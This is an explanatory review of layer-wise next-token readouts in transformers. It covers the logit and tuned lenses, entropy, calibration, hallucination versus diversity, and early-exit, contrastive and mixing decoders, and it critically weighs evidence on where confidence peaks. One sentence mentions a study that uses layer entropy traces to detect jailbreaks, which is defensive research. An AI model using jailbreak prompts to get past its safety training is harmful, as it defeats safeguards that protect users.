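# Model Confidence Across Layers and the Choice Between Factual and Diverse Output

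## Reading a next-token prediction from every layer

A transformer language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To choose each token, the model passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary decoding uses only the last layer's output. The same conversion also works on the output of any earlier layer, so a 28-layer model yields 28 predictions of the next token.

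Is a prediction from an earlier layer more or less confident than the final one, and could sampling from it give a user more truthful or more varied text? *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) generated answers from the individual layers of four Llama models and compared how often the answers were wrong with how much the correct ones varied. The answers to both questions depend on how one reads the layer and on what one means by confidence, truth and variety, since researchers use each of those words in more than one sense.

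### From internal state to probabilities

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's embedding (the vector that stands for it at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. If h_l is the state at layer l and F_l is the computation of that layer, then

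h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is narrow compared with the vocabulary. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) has a stream of 1,536 numbers, while such a model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

Three operations turn the state into a probability distribution. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift (some models skip subtracting the mean). The output matrix W_U, or unembedding, then multiplies the vector to produce one score, or logit, per token. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.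 They sum to about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

With a vocabulary of realistic size, this step takes substantial computation. In Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, one multiplication by the output matrix takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers, which matters for any method that reads predictions from many layers per token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

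The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied these operations to the intermediate layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and named the method the logit lens:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

Norm and W_U are the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and the method requires no training. At the last layer, the formula returns the model's ordinary output. At an earlier layer, it returns the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

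The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. In nostalgebraist's plots, the very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the network the distribution was often close to the final one. The final prediction was not always right. After "model with 175", intermediate layers predicted "million" and the last layers predicted a comma, but the actual text continued with "billion". In the post, nostalgebraist reported that uncertainty had usually fallen a long way by the middle layers, and suggested that this might lead to a better way of sampling from such models.

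The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. A network could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its internal state at every layer, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, two features of real transformers make this unlikely. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the network can easily learn to leave the state mostly unchanged. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

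The logit lens is still in everyday use. *PatchLens* (2026) explains its result to non-experts as the token a model would output if it had to stop at a given layer. The guide cautions that a token that leads at layer 10 may not lead at later layers, and that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a leading token. The logit lens also has known biases towards particular tokens, which matter for any claim about confidence at early layers.

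Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to deal with those faults. It inserts a small trained map between the earlier layer's state and the logit lens:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l adds what the missing layers would have added on average. Different layers may represent the same feature in different directions, and the square matrix A_l corrects for this. The map is fairly small because it reuses the model's own output matrix. For the largest GPT-2, whose stream has 1,600 numbers, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million.

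The training leaves the model itself frozen. It adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise, on average over ordinary text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the last layer's distribution p_L and the tuned lens's distribution q_l:

KL(p_L ‖ q_l) = Σ p_L(v) · log( p_L(v) / q_l(v) ), summed over all tokens v

This quantity is zero only when the two distributions agree. The target is the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. A tuned-lens reading therefore uses the state at layer l to approximate the last layer's output as closely as such a simple map can. If the predicted distribution is spread out, the state at layer l may not yet determine the output, or the map may be too simple to extract it. Kaplan's readouts have the same form, but he trains them to reproduce only the token the full model chose, not its whole distribution, so confidence figures from the two kinds of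 training are not strictly interchangeable.

### Confidence, entropy and temperature

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the most likely token. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, use it at every layer on multiple-choice questions. The maximum can be taken over the whole vocabulary or only over the permitted answers. Suppose the permitted answers are A and B, and a middle layer gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.02, and some unrelated word 0.30. The confidence over the whole vocabulary is 0.30, in the unrelated word, but it is 0.75, in A, if only A and B are counted and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which tests models as fake-news detectors, computes both versions. They agree closely on the study's large effects, but in the middle layers the top token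 is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

He et al. use a different measure of confidence, P(True), in which the model rates its own sampled answers. A layer could score high on P(True) while its next-token distributions are flat, or low while they are peaked.

Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the logit lens to compute entropy at each position of a text, then uses the resulting traces to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

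It is tempting to treat low entropy and high confidence as the same thing, but they can rank two distributions in opposite orders. Consider a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Distribution | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.77 bits |

The second distribution is more confident by its top token's probability but more uncertain by its entropy. Such cases can arise much more easily with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because a long tail of tiny probabilities can add a lot of entropy while barely changing the top token's probability. Two studies that disagree about where in a network confidence peaks may have used different measures of confidence.

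Temperature is the standard control for making a distribution sharper or flatter. The decoder divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 1, the logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). At T = 1/3, the logits triple to (6, 3, 0), and the probabilities become about (0.95, 0.05, 0.002). At T = 2, they are about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. For a single step, a higher temperature also always means higher entropy, which Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in several ways in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Moving to a different layer has no such guarantee, since an earlier layer can rank a different token first.

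The tripled logits also show why normalisation matters in the logit lens. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula without it, as W_U · h_l. In that version, tripling a state's length triples the logits and makes the reading much more confident, even though the state's direction is unchanged.

### Calibration

A confident prediction is only useful if the confidence means something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

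ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Say a model makes ten predictions at 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes well-known weaknesses of ECE. The result depends on how the predictions are binned. If eight of the ten predictions at 0.6 in the example were right, both bins would have a gap of 0.2, and the ECE would be 0.20. With all twenty predictions in one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. ECE also ignores the probabilities of all tokens except the top one. Finally, a perfect score doesn't require knowledge. If seven of ten pictures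 show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

For language models, calibration can also mean two different things. Mattei and Loureiro separate next-token calibration, which concerns the probability of the next token, from semantic calibration, which concerns whole answers to questions. The two are nearly the same when the answer is a single letter, but they can differ when it is a sentence, because a model may be unsure of the wording and quite sure of the fact.

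### Hallucination, diversity and pass@n

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues against equating hallucination with factual error, and defines a hallucination as an output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even though that answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024. He and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, and their hallucination score for a layer is the share of sampled answers that do not contain a correct one. The broad sense used here, a fluent output that is factually wrong or unsupported, covers all of these, but a method that lowers He and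 colleagues' error rate may not reduce hallucination as Bang and colleagues define it.

Diversity is how much repeated samples for the same prompt differ, whether in wording alone or in meaning. He and colleagues measure differences in meaning. They draw 50 answers per question, discard the wrong ones, group the rest by semantic similarity, and use the number of groups as their "creativity" score.

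For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n sampled answers is correct. Unlike single-answer accuracy, it captures a kind of diversity in a model's answers. For example, a model that always solves one of two problems and never the other has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves each problem half the time, independently on each attempt. With two attempts, the first model stays at 50% while the second reaches 75%, and with sixteen attempts the second is almost at 100%. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, note that the measure suits uses such as coding and theorem proving, where something can test the candidates and keep the one that works. A person who reads a single answer about a medical dose has no such test to rely on.

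There is no general reason to expect a flatter distribution, from any layer, to bring both honesty and variety. A layer that gives its top token a probability of 0.4 and is right 90% of the time is badly calibrated because its confidence is too low. A model that puts 0.25 on each of four options and is right a quarter of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its probabilities give no information about which option is correct. Kalai and colleagues make the corresponding point for their own measure of calibration, on which a uniform distribution over all plausible texts also scores perfectly.

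Good calibration does not prevent falsehoods either. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that even under ideal conditions, a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate. In the later paper's example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

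Flattening the distribution can make errors more likely. In the three-token example, suppose the first token is the true one. A random draw is wrong 33% of the time at T = 1 and 49% of the time at T = 2. If the second token were true instead, flattening would help a little, raising its chance from 0.24 to 0.31. The effect on truth therefore depends on whether the model already favours the right token, which we can't tell from the shape of the distribution.

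Spreading probability over many tokens at each step does not ensure useful variety either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The answers differ, but they would score zero on He and colleagues' creativity measure. A model can also spread probability across synonyms, so that samples differ in wording but agree in content.

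Mattei and Loureiro also describe a case in which raising the temperature at every step lowers the entropy of the whole text. Their toy model generates two tokens, each a 0 or a 1. The first is slightly more likely to be 1 than 0 (0.51 against 0.49). After a 1, the second token is almost a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certain. A low temperature strengthens the preference for starting with 1, so most texts have an unpredictable second token. A higher temperature evens out the first choice, so more texts start with 0 and have a nearly certain second token. Working through their numbers gives an entropy for the pair of about 1.55 bits at T = 0.1 and about 1.52 at T = 0.5. The drop is tiny, and they leave open how much it matters for real models, but it shows that per-step entropy is not a reliable measure of how varied the finished texts will be.

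### Generating from an earlier layer, contrasting it, or mixing it in

Once a readout exists, a decoder can use an earlier layer in three quite different ways.

A decoder can generate text directly from an intermediate layer, a method called early exit that was originally meant to save computation by skipping the layers above. He et al. generate from each layer in turn to compare the answers. Kaplan uses a confidence gate, so the decoder emits a token early only if the readout's top probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise runs the remaining layers as usual. The readout therefore has to be well calibrated, because a confidently wrong one will pass the gate. Computing later tokens also requires the stored states of earlier ones at every layer, so a decoder that skips layers has to fill in substitutes for the states it never computed.

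Early exit takes its answer from an earlier layer. A decoder can instead contrast that layer with the last one and favour tokens whose probability rises between the two. The best-known method of this kind of layer-contrastive decoding is DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make output more factual.

The last option is to mix the two distributions. Latent Exploration Decoding, a method from Tan and colleagues, keeps only the tokens that rank highest at the last layer, because earlier layers also put probability on tokens that make no sense in context. It looks up the probabilities of the remaining tokens in several layers below the last. It then adds these up from the last layer downwards, rescaling at each depth, and selects the running total with the highest entropy. The decoder tends to sample from that mixture when the last layer's confidence is low, and from the last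 layer alone when it is high.

An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the only tokens are A, B and C. The contrast divides each token's last-layer probability by its earlier-layer probability and rescales the results, while the mixture takes the plain average of the two probabilities.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (ordinary decoding) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
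| Earlier layer (early exit) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Mixture | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Contrast makes B the most probable token because B gained most between the layers. Mixing lowers B and raises C. If B is the true answer, contrast helps and the other two methods hurt, but if A is true, contrast is the one that hurts. The mixture's top token is more probable than the last layer's, yet its entropy is slightly higher (1.41 bits against 1.36), so entropy and top-token probability can rank confidence differently. Contrasting moves the prediction away from the earlier layer, while mixing moves it towards that layer. Evidence that one works on some task therefore doesn't support using the other, and neither result would show that the earlier layer is a good place to generate from.

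## The case that larger models are confident early and should be decoded there

Generating text directly from an earlier layer is the boldest of the three uses. The argument is that a transformer often settles on its next token well before the last layer, and a larger model should do so at a smaller fraction of its depth because it has more layers. The remaining layers mostly raise the probability of the token already chosen, which lowers the probability of other acceptable continuations. Text generated from the layer where the model settles should therefore be about as reliable as the full model's and more varied, and it should take less computation.

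The main evidence comes from He and colleagues, who report that hallucination and creativity rise and fall together across the layers of four Llama models, and that one layer in each model best balances the two. This layer tends to come early in the larger models, and confidence is significantly higher there.

### Tokens that settle early

Other work makes early confidence plausible. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reviews evidence that predictions stabilise in the middle of the network. It cites Din and colleagues, who used linear shortcuts to skip 13.8% of GPT-2's layers.

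Familiar names and phrases settle especially early. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues applied the logit lens to a 32-layer model as it generated a sentence about Puerto Rico joining the United States. After "Puerto", the token "Rico" was the top prediction from about layer 2 onwards. The first piece of "States" was the top prediction from about layer 12. The verb settled much later, with the upper-middle layers favouring "became" and "was" taking the lead only around layer 30. Bu and colleagues conclude that well-established concepts often emerge with high confidence in earlier layers, although those layers are otherwise ambiguous.

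In the same study, early stability was associated with correct answers. Bu and colleagues measured how similar each token's intermediate states were to its final state, and scored the token as more certain if this similarity was steady in the lower layers and then rose quickly. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered real search-engine questions, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 84% of the time.

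However, not every easy token settles early. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) traced the 32-layer Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. Tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation of its own would save at most 26% of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which should be easy to predict, needed all 32 layers. The token "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost that position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

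These observations support the claim about saving computation much better than the claim about variety. If "Rico" is already the top token with high confidence at layer 10, decoding from that layer gives "Rico" again, and the output is no more varied. If the top token still differs between layers, as with "became" and "was", decoding from an earlier layer gives a different token, but only because the prediction has not settled. An early layer could provide both reliability and variety only if its predictions had settled on the facts but not on the wording. That is possible, but evidence of early settling alone does not show it.

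### How He and colleagues compared the layers

He and colleagues tested four models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B). They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search-engine queries from Natural Questions. They drew 50 answers per question by speculative decoding, in which an early layer drafts tokens and the full model checks them.

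He et al. score each layer on hallucination (the share of wrong answers) and creativity (the number of distinct meanings among the correct answers). They combine the two scores, each weighted 0.5, into a Hallucination-Creativity Balanced score and call the layer with the highest balanced score optimal. Their results are below, with each layer's relative depth added.

| Model | Number of layers | Best-balanced layer | Relative depth |
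|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 10% |

For the 8B model, He and colleagues go on to prefer layer 8 or layer 6 over layer 30, on grounds of efficiency.

The confidence measure P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when evaluating a finished answer, so it does not indicate how sharply a layer's next-token distribution peaks.

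He and colleagues report high confidence at a layer they had selected by another criterion, the balance of creativity and hallucination. This shows that the layer's confidence is well above average, but not that it is the highest in the network. The finding is also not fully independent of the selection, because the combined score rewards layers whose answers are more often correct. If a model's ratings of its own answers track correctness at all, those layers will tend to get higher ratings too.

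### Four models and one exception

The size trend in the table looks weak. The best layer is at the same relative depth in the 1B and 7B models, and almost at the end in the 8B model. Only the 13B model fits the claim that the best layer comes earlier in larger models. Replacing the 8B model's layer 30 with layer 6 gives relative depths of 25%, 25%, 19% and 10%, which is a neat decline. But layer 6 was chosen for efficiency, and an early layer is always more efficient than a late one, so the replacement isn't evidence that the best balance comes early.

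The four models also come from different generations. The two Llama 2 models differ mainly in size, and the best layer moves from 25% of the depth in the smaller model to 10% in the larger, as the view predicts. Between the two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, it moves from 25% to 94%, which goes strongly against the view. He and colleagues state in their code repository that the best layers depend on the model but are consistent across tasks. That consistency is useful, but both tasks are short factual question answering, and consistency across tasks doesn't test the trend at more model sizes.

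The best layer also depends on the weights. To see how, suppose that both scores run from 0 to 1 and that the combined score is

w × creativity + (1 − w) × (1 − hallucination)

Suppose an early layer scores 0.9 on creativity and 0.7 on hallucination, while a late layer scores 0.3 on both. The early layer has the higher combined score at w = 0.5 (0.60 to 0.50), but the late layer does at w = 0.3 (0.58 to 0.48). They tie at w = 0.4, so a modest change in the weight given to errors can switch the best layer from the early one to the late one.

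Something similar must happen in any network where the layers with the most creative answers also make the most errors. No layer is best on both counts, so the weights decide which layer is chosen. A weight of 0.5 isn't neutral, because one score is a count of meanings and the other is a share of answers. Combining them requires a common scale, and the choice of scale fixes how many extra errors one extra meaning is worth. He and colleagues themselves say that deeper layers favour factual accuracy, so a user who cares only about accuracy has no reason to decode from earlier ones.

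### What the creativity score counts

A strength of the creativity score is that it ignores wrong answers, so a layer can't score well by producing varied nonsense. But this also means that more errors should lower the creativity score, all else equal. A layer that gets 45 of its 50 answers wrong has only five left, which can form at most five groups. He and colleagues instead report a trade-off in which creativity rises with errors, so the scoring rule alone does not produce it.

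However, the tasks limit what the measure can capture, because most trivia questions have one right answer. A model asked which planet has the largest volcano might answer "Mars" or "Mars, where Olympus Mons stands". These count as different only if the grouping treats the added detail as a difference in meaning. If it does, the score measures how much a model varies the framing of a known fact, which is very different from writing an original story or finding an unusual solution to a problem.

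Two later studies test the link between creativity and hallucination with broader measures. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) cite He and colleagues as evidence that the two vary together, and ask whether one causes the other. In both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced the output of one small component at a time with its average value, and ranked the components by how much this reduced creativity in story writing. Disabling several of the top ten this way also improved accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, clearly more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

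Glazer and colleagues then computed the average difference between a model's internal states when it wrote creative stories and when it wrote plain ones. They added this difference to the states at a middle layer, scaled by a strength from −2 to +2. As the strength increased, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 50.0% to 33.8% in the other. Surprise in stories, which they measured by how far meaning shifts between consecutive sentences, generally rose.

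This is better evidence for a trade-off than a comparison of layers could provide, because Glazer and colleagues changed the model's internal states and observed both effects. But it doesn't show which layer to exit at, because they kept the decoding procedure fixed. They also tested two models of similar size, so their results can't show a trend with size.

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on a model's internal states to predict whether a program it was writing would be creative. They measured creativity here as the share of programming techniques that do not appear in human solutions to the same problem. Probes on early layers predicted this best, which supports the idea that early layers carry information that matters for variety.

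Later in the same study, Banerjee and colleagues adjusted the next-token scores by adding the predictions of the five layers most linked to creativity and subtracting those of the five least linked. Novelty rose in Llama and Qwen models, while the share of programs that worked and obeyed the task's constraints did not fall. So in programming, at least, more variety need not mean more failures. The last layer still limited the choice, because the method considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability there. The useful layers also differed between models, and probes trained on Llama's programs did not help Qwen. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Glazer and colleagues repeated the search for a best exit layer.

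### Models trained for early exit

The code repository for He et al. directs users to versions of the four Llama models that were trained further with the LayerSkip recipe. That recipe is meant to make early layers usable for generation, so results from these versions may not carry over to ordinary models.

The recipe has two parts. One is layer dropout, in which the training procedure skips layers at random, so that the model learns to rely less on them. In the notation used earlier, each layer's update becomes

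h_(l+1) = h_l + M · F_l(h_l)

where M is 0 with some probability and 1 otherwise. The skipping probability is zero at the first layer and rises exponentially with depth. With the maximum of 10% that Elhoushi and colleagues used for most of these models, a layer halfway up drops out about 4% of the time.

The other part of LayerSkip's training is an early-exit loss. Ordinary training penalises only errors in the last layer's predictions. LayerSkip also penalises errors in predictions read from intermediate layers with the logit lens, giving more weight to later layers. This training changes the model itself and uses the actual next token in the text as its target, whereas the tuned lens leaves the model unchanged and learns to match the last layer's output.

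LayerSkip training makes a model's middle layer much easier to decode. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. At the middle layer of the ordinary Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 110,000, which is hardly better than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. After LayerSkip training, it is 12.2. At the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, it falls from 1,900 to 8.12.

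Accuracy on open questions improves much less. The table below gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions each model answered correctly in Elhoushi and colleagues' tests, generating from the middle layer alone and from the last layer.

| Model | Middle layer, ordinary | Middle layer, LayerSkip | Last layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 31.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 11.8 | 56.8 |
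| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 14.8 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.4 | 11.4 | 66.3 |

On Natural Questions, none of the middle layers reached 5%, even with the special training. Middle layers scored higher on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ordinary Llama 2 13B scored 49.2% at its middle layer and 55.2% at its last, while the 7B model scored 38.9% and 46.0%. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so errors can't accumulate, and because that token comes from a handful of options instead of the whole vocabulary.

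These figures give some support for a size effect. At its middle layer, the ordinary 13B model reaches about 89% of its final MMLU score, compared with about 85% for the 7B model. On TriviaQA, it is the only ordinary model that gets more than 1% right from its middle layer. After LayerSkip training, though, the 13B model's middle layer does slightly worse than the 7B's.

Training also differed between the two sizes. Elhoushi and colleagues trained each early exit of the 7B model on one step in 8, but each early exit of the 13B model on only one step in 39, with a smaller weight on early layers. A difference in best layer between the two models may therefore reflect training as well as size. If anything, less exit training should have made the larger model's early layers harder to use, so it is surprising that layer 4 of 40 worked best.

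### When the full model checks the draft

Speculative decoding is a possible explanation. In Elhoushi and colleagues' version, the model drafts several tokens by exiting at a chosen early layer, and the remaining layers then check the whole draft at once. The decoder keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement, inserts the full model's token there, and starts a new draft.

Suppose layer 4 drafts "The answer is Venus", and the full model keeps the first three words but replaces "Venus" with "Mars". The output is then "The answer is Mars". When the decoder always takes the most likely token, the output is the same as the full model's would have been, whichever layer wrote the draft. With random sampling, the standard acceptance rule preserves the full model's distribution. Bad drafts from an early layer therefore only make generation slower.

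He and colleagues drew their answers this way, which matters a great deal for their results. If the check was exact, the choice of layer should have had no systematic effect on hallucination or creativity, and the best-balanced layer would have been best only by chance. That would fit the scattered positions of the best layers in their results (4, 8, 30 and 4). It would also explain how layer 4 of the 13B model could have the best balance when generating from layer 20 alone answers only 11.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly.

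If the check was looser and accepted some drafted tokens without the full model's agreement, results could differ between layers. Each answer would then blend an early layer's draft with the full model's corrections. This would not show that layer 4 can be trusted on its own, or how confident it is, though it might be a good way to generate text and worth studying as one.

### The size trend in other models

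Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested a wider range of models and found that larger ones, particularly those above 20 billion parameters, do tend to suit early exit better. Their score for exiting at layer l of a model with L layers is

A_l = S_l^α · ((L − l) / L)^(1−α)

Here S_l is the similarity between that layer's output and the last layer's, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other factor is the share of layers that the exit would skip, and α sets the balance between the two. A model's overall score is the average over all its intermediate layers. The score is high when early layers already resemble the last one, so it measures the early settling that the argument describes. The formula does not raise the score when an early layer's output is more varied than the last layer's.

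Wei and colleagues also estimated how much an ideal exit rule could save. Their rule could look ahead at the last layer's output, and exited only where the similarity was high enough to keep the loss of accuracy to about five percentage points. On MMLU, it skipped 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, and 7.3% in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b, which is still a small part of the network. Newer generations of models were also less suited to early exit than older ones. Elhoushi and colleagues similarly found far higher perplexity in the early layers of Llama 3 than in those of Llama 2, and suggested that longer training was the cause. Changes in how developers train newer models may therefore partly or wholly offset any trend for larger models to settle earlier.

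*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tests the effect of size more cleanly by comparing models from one family, Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and no LayerSkip training. It uses the logit lens to find the layer where the divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and the layer where the top five tokens begin to overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives both layers as percentages of total depth for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

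| Model size | Divergence halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 79% | 86% |
| 7B | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 85% | 96% |
| 32B | 95% | 97% |

The larger models settle slightly later relative to their depth, which is the opposite of what the view predicts. Hu and colleagues describe the increase as mild and caution that both measures are simple and somewhat unstable. The logit lens can also be misleading at shallow layers. A third measure in the same study, which does not use the logit lens, finds the depth at which layers stop cancelling features in the residual stream and start reinforcing them. On HellaSwag, this depth stays between 58% and 69% at all four sizes. Larger models in this family have more layers after that point, but they do not reach it at a smaller fraction of their depth.

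## The case that confidence is highest at or near the last layer

Hu and colleagues measured how closely each layer's prediction resembles the final one. Their results do not show where confidence peaks, because a layer can favour the same tokens as the last layer with much lower confidence. Two related views place the peak at or near the last layer. In the first, successive layers rule out candidates, so entropy falls and confidence rises until the last layer. In the second, confidence peaks slightly earlier, and the last layer or two lower it, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The views differ only about the last few layers, so evidence that confidence is low in early layers supports both.

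### Entropy from the first layer to the last

The clearest evidence that confidence rises until the last layer comes from Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, a different group from the one behind Latent Exploration Decoding. They read a next-token distribution from every layer of several Qwen and Llama models. In every model, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero at the top. It fell gradually in the Qwen models but suddenly, within the last three layers, in the Llama models.

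Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Tan, Wang and colleagues compared the entropy of readings taken at the input and output of each part. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward parts raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, left it about the same in layers 7 to 26, and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. In the Llama models, the feed-forward parts raised entropy slightly in almost every layer and lowered it only in the last.

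These curves are harder to interpret because the study's formula for intermediate layers omits the final normalisation. If the code omits it too, part of the fall in entropy could come from hidden states growing in norm with depth, which makes the logits larger.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They treat entropy as a rough count of the tokens that are still plausible. A distribution spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so 10 bits corresponds to 1,024 equally likely tokens and 1 bit to two.

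To check this interpretation, Ali and colleagues defined a layer's candidates as the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four models, changes in entropy from layer to layer tracked changes in the number of candidates, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many candidates. The researchers therefore call a rise in entropy "expansion", in which a layer adds candidates, and a fall "pruning", in which it removes them.

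The balance of expansion and pruning depended on the model family. GPT models started with high entropy and gradually sharpened their predictions, which broadly fits the first view. In Llama models, entropy started low, rose to a long plateau, and fell only near the end. Within a family, models of different sizes reached a given entropy at about the same fraction of their depth. Ali and colleagues conclude that entropy follows no simple monotonic trend.

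The low starting entropy in Llama does not fit either late-peak view well. Taken at face value, it means that the model is more confident in the first few layers than in the middle ones. It also conflicts with the high early entropy that Tan, Wang and colleagues found in Llama models. Differences in prompts or normalisation could explain the conflict, and the logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. In both studies, though, Llama's entropy drops near the last layer.

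Ali and colleagues also tested whether expansion matters by skipping layers while models answered MMLU questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping expansion layers usually did more damage than skipping pruning layers, although the reverse held for one instruction-tuned Gemma model. A layer that makes the prediction less confident can therefore be essential to a correct answer. Position may explain part of the effect in Llama, since its entropy rises early and skipping an early layer disrupts every layer above it.

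### Early guesses at common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to study what early layers predict when their confidence is low. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The early layers mostly predicted very common tokens, such as "the" and other short function words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up about 34% of the final predictions but more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer. About 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was not among the thousand most common, the prediction almost always changed.

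Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The first layers have gathered little context, and without context the best guess is whatever is most frequent in the language. Later layers add context and replace the guess.

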